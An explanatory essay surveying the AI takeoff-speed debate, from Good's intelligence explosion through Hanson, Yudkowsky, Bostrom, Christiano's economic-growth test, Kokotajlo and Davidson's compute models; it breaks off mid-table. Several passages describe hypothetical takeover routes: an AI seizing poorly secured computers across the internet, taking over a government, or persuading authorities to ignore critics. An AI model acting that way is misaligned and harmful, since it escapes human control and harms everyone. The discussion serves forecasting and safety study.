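# Is AI takeoff slow so far, and what would follow if AGI were close?

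## What takeoff means, and the debate up to 2014

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, or to a world that such AI has transformed. In most accounts it begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, sets a higher bar for AGI, defining it as systems "generally smarter than humans". Takeoff ends with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A timeline, by contrast, is a forecast of when a stated milestone, usually AGI, will arrive.

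Timelines and takeoff speeds can come in any combination. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2043 has a short timeline and a slow takeoff. One who expects no AGI until 2070 and superintelligence a month later has a long timeline and a fast takeoff. A commenter in the online discussion *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* described how a long timeline and a fast takeoff could occur together. In the commenter's example, the first AI with transformative uses takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Both amounts are so large that reaching either would take a long time. But the second is only about three times the first, so developers who can train the first AI may be able to train superintelligence a year later.

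Some people think timelines and takeoff speed are linked in practice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because of "compute overhang", a stock of computer chips that better software could suddenly put to use. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning: if AGI comes soon, less spare hardware will be available and fewer companies will have to coordinate. One reader replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that no company can simply choose a slow takeoff.

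### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of a fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes the process as a chain in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines.

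Good's argument is close to true by definition up to the first redesign, but an explosion requires the process to repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that Good left this idea implicit. Repetition alone is not enough either. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, which designs one 5 percent better again, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements continue for ever, but ability levels off about 21 percent above where it started. Good's argument therefore depends on a premise about returns: each round of improvement must add enough ability to make the next round at least comparably productive.

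In a standard equation that makes this exact, the AI's capability *A* grows at a rate of *kAʳ*, where *k* is a constant and *r* measures the returns.

- If *r* is below 1, capability may keep rising, but more slowly than an exponential.
- If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

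The model must stop fitting the world before growth becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a condition that this equation hides, which is the time each round of improvement takes. If building each new generation of AI takes some fixed number of months, growth can still be extremely rapid, but it cannot become infinite at a set date, however large the gains per generation. Recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI doing the work that produces better AI, can therefore explode, grow steadily or fizzle, and Good's passage gives no way to tell which.

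Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but the error doesn't undermine the takeoff argument, which concerns only what would happen once such a machine existed.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over Good's idea in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts as a book. "Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities.

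Yudkowsky's central claim was about feedback, which *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates with bonds. A bond that pays steady interest adds to the holder's money along a straight line, while reinvesting the interest in more bonds makes the total grow exponentially. Human researchers improving AI resemble the first case because their brains stay the same. Once an AI improves its own ability to make improvements, Yudkowsky expected progress either to die out or to accelerate very rapidly. A soft takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a condition Yudkowsky called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

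Yudkowsky also thought that a sudden gain in hardware could turn a slow feedback loop into a fast one. An AI that would otherwise need fifty years to make its planned improvements might take over poorly secured computers across the internet, or rent a great many, and start growing rapidly, much as a pile of uranium goes critical when someone adds more. Brain size in the human lineage grew about fivefold over some five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

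Hanson started from an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the gains to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers in this way in 1962. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and videoconferencing in 1968, but he had lost most of the funding by the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools rest on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because little of what the team produced quickly made the team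 itself better.

Hanson's other argument, restated in *Foom Debate, Again*, was that overall growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors had no such effect. The gains also spread more equally with each transition, which Hanson attributes to better sharing of innovations. He therefore thinks it unlikely that one new factor, an AI's ability to redesign its own mind, would let a "small project machine in a basement" take over the world within a weekend. Hanson called this record a weak guide, though a useful one. Yudkowsky objected that such comparisons become "reference class tennis", in which each side offers its favourite analogy and there are always more to offer.

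Hanson thought machine intelligence might make the world economy double in months, so his view should not be classed as slow growth. He rejected local growth, in which one project outgrows everyone else combined. Whether that can happen depends largely on how much rivals can benefit from the leader's improvements. The gains spread if rivals can get most of the leader's discoveries by copying them, buying them or hiring people who know them, but may not if the discoveries are used directly to improve one system that nobody else can inspect.

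Readers at the time challenged Yudkowsky's keyhole argument. One noted that the growth constant in a compound-interest equation can take any value, so the mathematics doesn't distinguish fast from slow. Another asked how someone who thought the trajectory unpredictable could rule out a takeoff of six months or more. Yudkowsky replied that human timescales cover a narrow range, and that an AI's progress would probably be either too slow to matter to us or too fast to follow. That inference would be fair if nothing tied the process to human timescales. The second reader answered that many things do, at least early on, because people do the first work on the AI and it continues to depend on a human economy for its parts.

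The technology has since developed in ways neither man expected. Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be emulations of scanned human brains, but machine learning has advanced far faster than brain emulation. A few very conspicuous companies build the leading systems, in some of the world's largest data centres rather than in basements.

### Bostrom's three classes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate its most widely used vocabulary. Bostrom measured takeoff by the calendar time between a machine of roughly human-level intelligence and one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. That endpoint is further off than superintelligence as defined above. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed matters because it limits which responses are possible. A government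 would have time to legislate during a takeoff that lasted decades, but could do almost nothing during one that lasted a few hours.

*Superintelligence 6*, an October 2014 reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises Bostrom's argument. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom expected the effort to rise as AI neared human level and attracted money, and to rise faster after "crossover", when the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thought recalcitrance might well fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

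The guide expresses doubt about this, using Google to show how far off crossover can be. Suppose Google's search engine becomes 10 percent faster to use. If staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working day searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time, and its next improvement arrives sooner by about that much. The feedback stays tiny until a product does most of the work that goes into making it. Bostrom had also suggested that a new human-level AI could leap ahead by reading the whole internet. A commenter on the guide asked why its developers would not already have had it read the internet before it reached that level. Later events support the commenter's point, as developers trained language models on much of the public internet years before anyone thought them a match for people.

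Later writers mostly use shorter periods. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, calls a takeoff soft if it lasts years or decades and hard if it lasts minutes, days or months. A five-year takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms but soft, or slow, in the usual later terms. Even that usage varies. In the discussion of the word "slow", one participant remarked that some people mean more than ten years by it and others more than six months.

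### Speed and continuity

"Slow" has also come to mean "smooth", which is a separate property. A takeoff is smooth, or continuous, if capabilities grow roughly as past progress would suggest, without a sudden leap. That growth can still be very fast. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is constant, but anyone watching for effects on daily life would see a sudden change.

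A smooth takeoff may even bring powerful AI sooner. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with two curves that end at the same point, one rising gradually and the other jumping late. The gradual curve is higher at every date before the end, so the world with the "slow" takeoff has more capable AI until then. Stating a takeoff's length in months or years, with a defined start and finish, is therefore more informative than calling it "slow" or "fast".

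### What "is takeoff slow now?" asks

Whether takeoff has begun depends on how its start is defined. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and calls the criteria for whether this has happened generally ambiguous. By that description, takeoff may have begun years ago. By Bostrom's, it begins only when AI reaches human level, so gradual progress before then is part of the timeline to human-level AI and doesn't settle how fast takeoff will be. If AGI already exists, as some people maintain, the months that have passed without a superintelligence rule out a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, but not a moderate one.

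The answer also depends on whether one measures the capabilities of AI systems, the speed of AI research, or the economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains how capabilities and economic growth can diverge. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which AI supplies 0.1, and AI's contribution doubles every year while the rest stays constant. After seven years, total output has risen by less than 13 percent. In the tenth year alone, it rises from about 151 to 202. The technology has improved at a steady rate throughout, yet about half of the decade's growth in output comes in the final year. Paul Christiano's 2018 test for slow takeoff relies on economic growth, so it can give a different result from a test of what AI systems can do.

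It is also unclear whether the present rate of progress predicts the later rate. In Hanson's history it usually would have, since there were only three great accelerations in a few million years. But those who expect recursive self-improvement to work have a specific reason to think this case is different, and many of them predict a slow start. OpenAI wrote that even if the transition began slowly, it expected the final stages to go quickly. Years of steady progress are compatible with both that forecast and Hanson's. Distinguishing between them would require evidence about how much of the work of building each new AI system the previous one does, and how long each round of this feedback loop takes.

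## 2018 to 2022: measuring takeoff by economic growth

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that can be checked against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. A companion version uses eight-year and two-year intervals. If the intervals could overlap, any growing economy would meet the definition, because a year in which output doubles always falls inside a four-year period in which it more than doubles.

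To double in eight years, output must grow by about 9 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes 19 percent, in two years 41 percent and in one year 100 percent. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. In effect, the test measures how long growth takes to rise from today's rate to 100 percent. Growth of 6, 12, 24 and 48 percent in successive years would more than double the economy, so a jump to 100 percent in the fifth year would still count as a slow takeoff. A rise from 3 percent to 10 and then to 100 would count as a fast one.

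Christiano's slow takeoff is therefore very quick by ordinary standards. Unlike Bostrom's, it starts when AI first has large effects on the economy, whether or not anyone has built AGI.

### Why weaker systems might transform the economy first

Christiano argued from two premises: developers can build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before the powerful one, and the worse version is already very valuable. He expected AI that could push economic growth to around 50 percent to arrive years before AI that could push it to 100 percent. Yudkowsky quotes a financial version of the argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of their online debate. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits for six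 months.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it, so the feedback Good described would speed up progress gradually. Christiano still expected runaway growth eventually, but he thought a period of very rapid growth would come first.

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The biological differences are modest, yet humans have had a vastly greater effect on the world. If AI followed that pattern, a system just short of human level would be nearly useless. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or inventing tools, so a few small changes could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies constantly select their systems for usefulness, so he thought they were unlikely to miss such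 an easy gain.

### The search for precedents

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which the world economy had failed a test of this kind. It took historical estimates of gross world product and, for each doubling that took *n* years, looked for an earlier doubling that took 4*n* years or less. It found none in two cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though apparently no earlier doubling had taken 24,000 years or less. Records for the second case are so sparse that AI Impacts had to extrapolate, estimating that a doubling at the pace of growth before 10,000 BC would have taken about 45,000 years.

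The industrial revolution counts as slow, and so does the growth that followed 1300, though only on a technicality. Output doubled over the three centuries after 1300. It had also doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, but not in the 1,200 years ending in 1300, because world output fell between 1100 and 1300.

A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have precedents, but only from periods whose output figures are closer to guesses than measurements. The history of individual technologies also suggests gradual change. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a low base rate for large technological jumps. But it excludes the moment when a new kind of thing first works, and Yudkowsky thought AGI would be such a case.

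### Yudkowsky's replies and Christiano's answers

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay point by point on 14 September 2021, then debated him. He mainly disputed the premise that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect. He argued that a precursor can contain 95 percent of a technology and have far less than 10 percent of its impact. For example, chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon, and nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

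Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would have a similar threshold. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons sets off the next. The reaction dies out if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last but keeps growing at 1.001 times, so a small difference in design can completely change how the pile behaves. An AI that was mediocre at improving AI might therefore come only a month, or an hour, before an excellent one. Christiano's premise that the mediocre one would come first would then be true, but it wouldn't make takeoff any slower.

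Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that economic statistics would give any warning. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay came from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add little to output. He expected growth to stay near its trend until an AI strong enough to bypass human institutions killed everyone. Investment might not give much warning either, because investors often crowd into the wrong part of a field. The Wright brothers, for example, built their aircraft with a tiny share of what the world was spending on transport.

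Christiano replied that AI could contribute first in factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors and data centres, and that it was unlikely that every country would forbid all of this. The two resumed the following week in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, where the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra added that hardware research, software and shipping logistics face little regulation and rarely deal with the public. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying that if AI came to speed up the whole cycle of chip manufacturing, that would be a much more important part of an explosion than he usually imagined, even if world output rose by only 10 percent.

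The same conversation narrowed the dispute about thresholds. Christiano suggested asking how long any given AI system would need, working without people, to improve itself explosively. He thought this time would fall smoothly, perhaps by half each year. All three accepted that a system needing two years would exist before one needing two hours. They disagreed about whether it would exist more than two years earlier, which would let it finish first and make takeoff slower. At Christiano's guessed rate, getting from two years to two hours would take about thirteen years. Cotra restated the disagreement as one about how long the first system capable of explosive self-improvement would need. Yudkowsky expected it to need very little time, and Christiano expected it to need a lot.

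Both men also had to explain AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky counted it as a jump that believers in smooth progress should have found surprising. Christiano reviewed the history of Go programs and found that they had improved fairly steadily from 1980 to 2015. He first estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later system, was about five years ahead of that trend, then raised the estimate to about ten. He argued that a well-funded laboratory could overtake the hobbyists and small teams because hardly anyone had invested in computer Go before. He thought that by the time AI could transform the economy, companies would have invested trillions of dollars and already taken the easy gains.

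That is a reasonable explanation, but it makes the forecast depend on where money is spent. Christiano accepted this, saying he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from a historical total of $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

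### What each would count as evidence

Christiano wanted predictions that could be tested before any catastrophe. He proposed world economic growth of 10 percent in a single year, which he thought very likely to happen before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that this would look much more like Christiano's future than his own, provided AI had clearly caused it and the economy was not simply recovering from a pandemic. Christiano also expected revenue from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, to climb quickly to some starting level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky suggested that he might win if revenue grew less steadily, but worried that competition would keep it well below the product's value. They did not agree on terms for either bet.

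Yudkowsky also said that trillions of dollars of investment in AI, matched by trillions in revenue, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Christiano complained that the model predicted nothing strange before the end, so he could not tell what it ruled out in the nearer term. Later that night Yudkowsky weakened his claim about trillions, writing that that much money might go into what looked like AI research while the system that ended the world came from an odd prototype off to one side. Ordinary growth is not evidence for or against a theory that allows it until the last day.

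Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed on one event to forecast. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. Christiano wrote that if this happened, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

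Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should, on this result alone, now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. One reader thought this shift was far too large, given how little effort either seemed to have spent on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He had also explained in advance that the bet would provide little evidence about continuity, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and a surprise there was compatible with smooth progress in crowded, lucrative fields. The result is better evidence that Christiano's timelines were too long than that takeoff will be sudden.

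*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. In a later comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he recalled giving a 30 percent chance in 2018 to a fast takeoff as the growth test defines it, and he raised that estimate to between 40 and 50 percent. Almost all of that probability was for futures that only narrowly met the test's definition of fast. He gave less than 10 percent to the kind of abrupt leap that Yudkowsky's side had in mind.

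### How fast AI's output would have to grow

The same comment uses a simple model to show where the boundary lies. The model assumes that AI and people are perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of what each produces. Human output stays at 1, while AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
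|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.012 | 1.012 | |
| −3 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 2.4% |
| −2 | 0.111 | 1.111 | 7.1% |
| −1 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

In the four years before that doubling, total output grows from about 1.01 to 2, a factor of 1.98. This is roughly 1 percent short of the doubling the test requires, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though growth had already passed through 7, 20 and 50 percent. Christiano pointed out that ordinary growth in human output would reverse this result. If human output rises by 3 percent a year, total output grows 2.19-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow.

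Whether takeoff counts as slow depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. If human output is again fixed at 1 and AI output grows 2.5-fold each year, total output grows 2.85-fold over the four years, which comfortably passes the test for slow takeoff. If AI output quadruples each year, the total grows only 1.5-fold, which clearly fails. Christiano thought AI's economic output was growing more than threefold a year when he wrote the comment, so on this model alone he would have expected a fast takeoff.

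He had several reasons to expect something slower. The main one was complementarity, which means that people and AI produce more together than they would in total if each worked alone. For example, an AI that writes code but cannot plan a project is worth more to a company that employs planners. The model can include this effect as a bonus equal to half the square root of AI output. When people and AI would each produce 1 alone, they then produce 2.5 together. With AI output still tripling every year, total output grows about 2.5-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is clearly slow. The bonus makes this difference because it arrives early, and is already 0.05 when AI's own output is only 0.01.

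AI systems that can handle only short tasks need people to organise longer ones. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30 percent chance that this kind of complementarity would be enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow. A commenter replied that complementarity would be too small to matter, citing Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If people are the slow part, a company gains most by removing them, and the period in which people and AI work together may not last long. Christiano granted that there were plausible arguments of this kind. Which side is right depends on how long human help remains worth the delay it causes.

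AI progress also requires new computers and large training runs, so doubling the number of AI workers would not double the rate of discovery, and investment cannot keep rising at its recent pace indefinitely. But AI companies might assign a far larger share of their AIs to AI research than the share of people who do it. Progress could then accelerate once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions and transformed the wider economy. Christiano concluded that takeoff would probably look fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending mostly on the value one assigns to AI research.

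### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of AI Impacts' search for precedents, had already objected to using output at all. He argued that the important event is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this and faster growth, but they might be different advances, and each would take a different amount of time to have its effect. Anyone who expects the two to happen together therefore needs an argument for it.

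Kokotajlo listed several ways the point of no return could come first. Taking over a government might need only one very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run, whereas speeding up the world economy requires AIs cheap enough to replace workers everywhere, along with new factories and products. Rival powers might keep their best systems secret and off the market. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on safety measures. An AI with harmful goals might not need to seize power if it could persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people worried about it.

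Kokotajlo offered European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and in his view it was already too late for other societies to reverse it. Yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disputed the economic claim, arguing that someone watching the right figures would have noticed an acceleration before 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. World population growth had also doubled, from 0.09 to 0.18 percent a year.

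Kokotajlo answered that an observer could first have been confident of a new trend in about 1700, and that the point of no return had passed by then. But he conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. The figures are too uncertain to settle the matter, and the commenter was mostly using population as a stand-in for output. The exchange weakens the historical precedent but not the main argument, which requires only that the two delays differ.

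That argument did not persuade Christiano either. According to Kokotajlo, who discussed it with him, he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. His reason was that companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier ones, so each generation could spread through the economy in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. That could be true of software but not of anything that needs a factory or a permit.

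Output has other weaknesses as a measure of technological progress. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's argument, cited economic research showing that inventions such as the steam engine and the computer can at first depress growth, because businesses must pay to reorganise around them. Price statistics can also understate a technical revolution. If AI makes half of the goods in a typical basket almost free and leaves the prices of the rest nearly unchanged, the price of the basket falls by about half, whether the affected goods become a hundred or ten thousand times cheaper.

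Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that small failures give warning of larger ones, many different AI systems exist, several groups build them, people in general take the risks seriously, and the world has already become visibly strange. A takeoff can be slow by his definition and fast by Christiano's, or the reverse. If new products take years to spread, the world may have plenty of warning and still see growth jump from 3 percent to 300 percent without stopping at 30. In the reverse case, a government might requisition the country's computing centres and build an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. That system could quickly outmanoeuvre its opponents yet be far too expensive to transform the economy, which might then take four years to double. Kokotajlo admitted that his conditions lacked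 precise thresholds, but he thought it better to refine them than to use an exact measure of the wrong thing.

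## 2021 to 2025: models of AI speeding up its own development

In the early 2020s researchers began to calculate takeoff speed from recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop they expected to cause takeoff. To estimate how many years takeoff would last, a modeller has to decide how much research AI can do at each level of ability, and how much a given amount of research improves AI.

### Davidson's forecast of 2023

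Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modelled the transition from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that businesses would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year, whether or not they have. If businesses used AI at the 20 percent level wherever it was profitable, annual world output would rise by about $10 trillion. The endpoint is close to AGI, so Davidson's takeoff ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins.

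Davidson divided a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the fully capable AI than the 20 percent AI. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half as many operations doubles it. Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, but he considered anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. The evidence was thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would put the gap at about 90,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a factor nearer 100.

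Effective compute rises when algorithms improve, when computation gets cheaper and when companies spend more on their largest training runs. Davidson expected human effort alone to increase it about tenfold every two years, which would close a 10,000-fold gap in eight years. Modelling investment more fully lengthened this to twelve years, and letting AI help with the research shortened it to five.

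AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a research project. People can then put twice as much effort into each remaining task, so output doubles as long as AI keeps pace on its share. If AI does far more than keep pace, output rises further, until the human tasks limit it. Davidson's best guess about that bottleneck implies that automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, with output multiplied by 1.25 to 2 at 20 percent automation, 2 to 8 at 50 percent and 4 to 64 at 75 percent.

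Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. A tenth of them took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years. The median is shorter than the five years in the best-guess case because many simulations used a smaller gap, and some made AI research easier to automate than other work. The median date for full automation was 2043. Davidson's personal estimate, which also allowed for sudden jumps and for delays in putting AI to use, had a median of three years and a wider range, from about four months to twenty years.

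Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI, mainly because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reproduces a rough calculation that a developer could run about 100 million copies of an AGI on a tenth of the computers that trained it over four months. If doubling the quality of AI software by then took 4 million researcher-years, a hundred times as much as in 2023, the copies could do it in weeks. This assumes they can divide the work without much duplication.

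Since 2023 the inputs have grown faster than Davidson assumed. In the model, investors "wake up" to AI's value in about 2034, which *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* found much too late when the forecast came out. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two and a half years, but *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson 2025) put the doubling time at about six months. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden 2025) estimated that effective compute had recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years without any help from AI.

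The 2043 date therefore looks late, but the three-year figure is harder to judge. Part of the recent growth came from a surge in spending. In Davidson's model, such a surge speeds up progress only until the largest training runs use as many of the world's chips as they can. If the surge comes before AI reaches the 20 percent mark, it leaves less room for growth during the takeoff. Timing the takeoff also requires knowing when AI reaches that mark, and Davidson warned that the share of tasks AI can perform would be hard to measure.

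### When software progress feeds on itself

Eth and Davidson asked what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research if nobody added any chips. Progress would then come only from better software, which lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. If progress still kept accelerating, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

They illustrated it with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers take three months to write the next six papers, four researchers then take four and a half months to write eighteen, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and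 so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. Since each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, progress accelerates whenever the next doubling needs less than twice as much research.

The general condition uses a number *r*, the number of times software doubles when *E*, the total research ever done on it, doubles. The level of software is then proportional to *Eʳ*. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, the research done each month is proportional to the level of software, so *E* grows at a rate of *kEʳ*. This is the earlier equation for Good's argument, with accumulated research in place of capability.

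Once *E* has doubled, doubling it again takes twice as much research, but the work goes 2ʳ times as fast, so the second doubling takes 2/2ʳ, or 2^(1 − *r*), times as long as the first. Software doubles once for every 1/*r* doublings of research, so each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one.

| *r* | Time for each doubling of total research, compared with the last | Time for each doubling of software, compared with the last | Software progress |
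|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 1.35 | slows down |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | steady exponential growth |
| 1.4 | 0.76 | 0.82 | accelerates |

Progress can be fast at first even in a fizzle. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months before progress becomes sluggish. If *r* is 3, the next three doublings after the first month take 19 days, 12 days and less than 8 days. *r* must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what any program can do on a given set of chips. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate one another's work, which brings both the fizzle and the explosion closer to steady growth but leaves the threshold between them at *r* = 1.

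### Published estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for several fields. Eth and Davidson report its central estimates as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant, then adjusted for gains that these estimates leave out, such as new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. Their best guess was that *r* is between about 1 and 4.

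Epoch AI measured effort in image recognition by counting the people who published papers in the field, without accounting for their skill or how much computing power they had. It measured progress by the computing power needed to train a system, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how much is needed to run one.

Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for such problems one at a time. They started from 1.4 and doubled it, because cheaper training also lets companies train more capable systems. Adding improvements made after training raised it to 4. They then cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because they expected returns to worsen by 2030. The final range was 0.4 to 3.6. Each correction is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so whether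 the estimate exceeds the threshold depends on judgement.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objected to the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separated the efficiency of AI researchers from the share of research tasks they can do at all, and showed that an intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

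Tadepalli obtained an *r* of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks, the second calculated from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warned against reading that as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

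| Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
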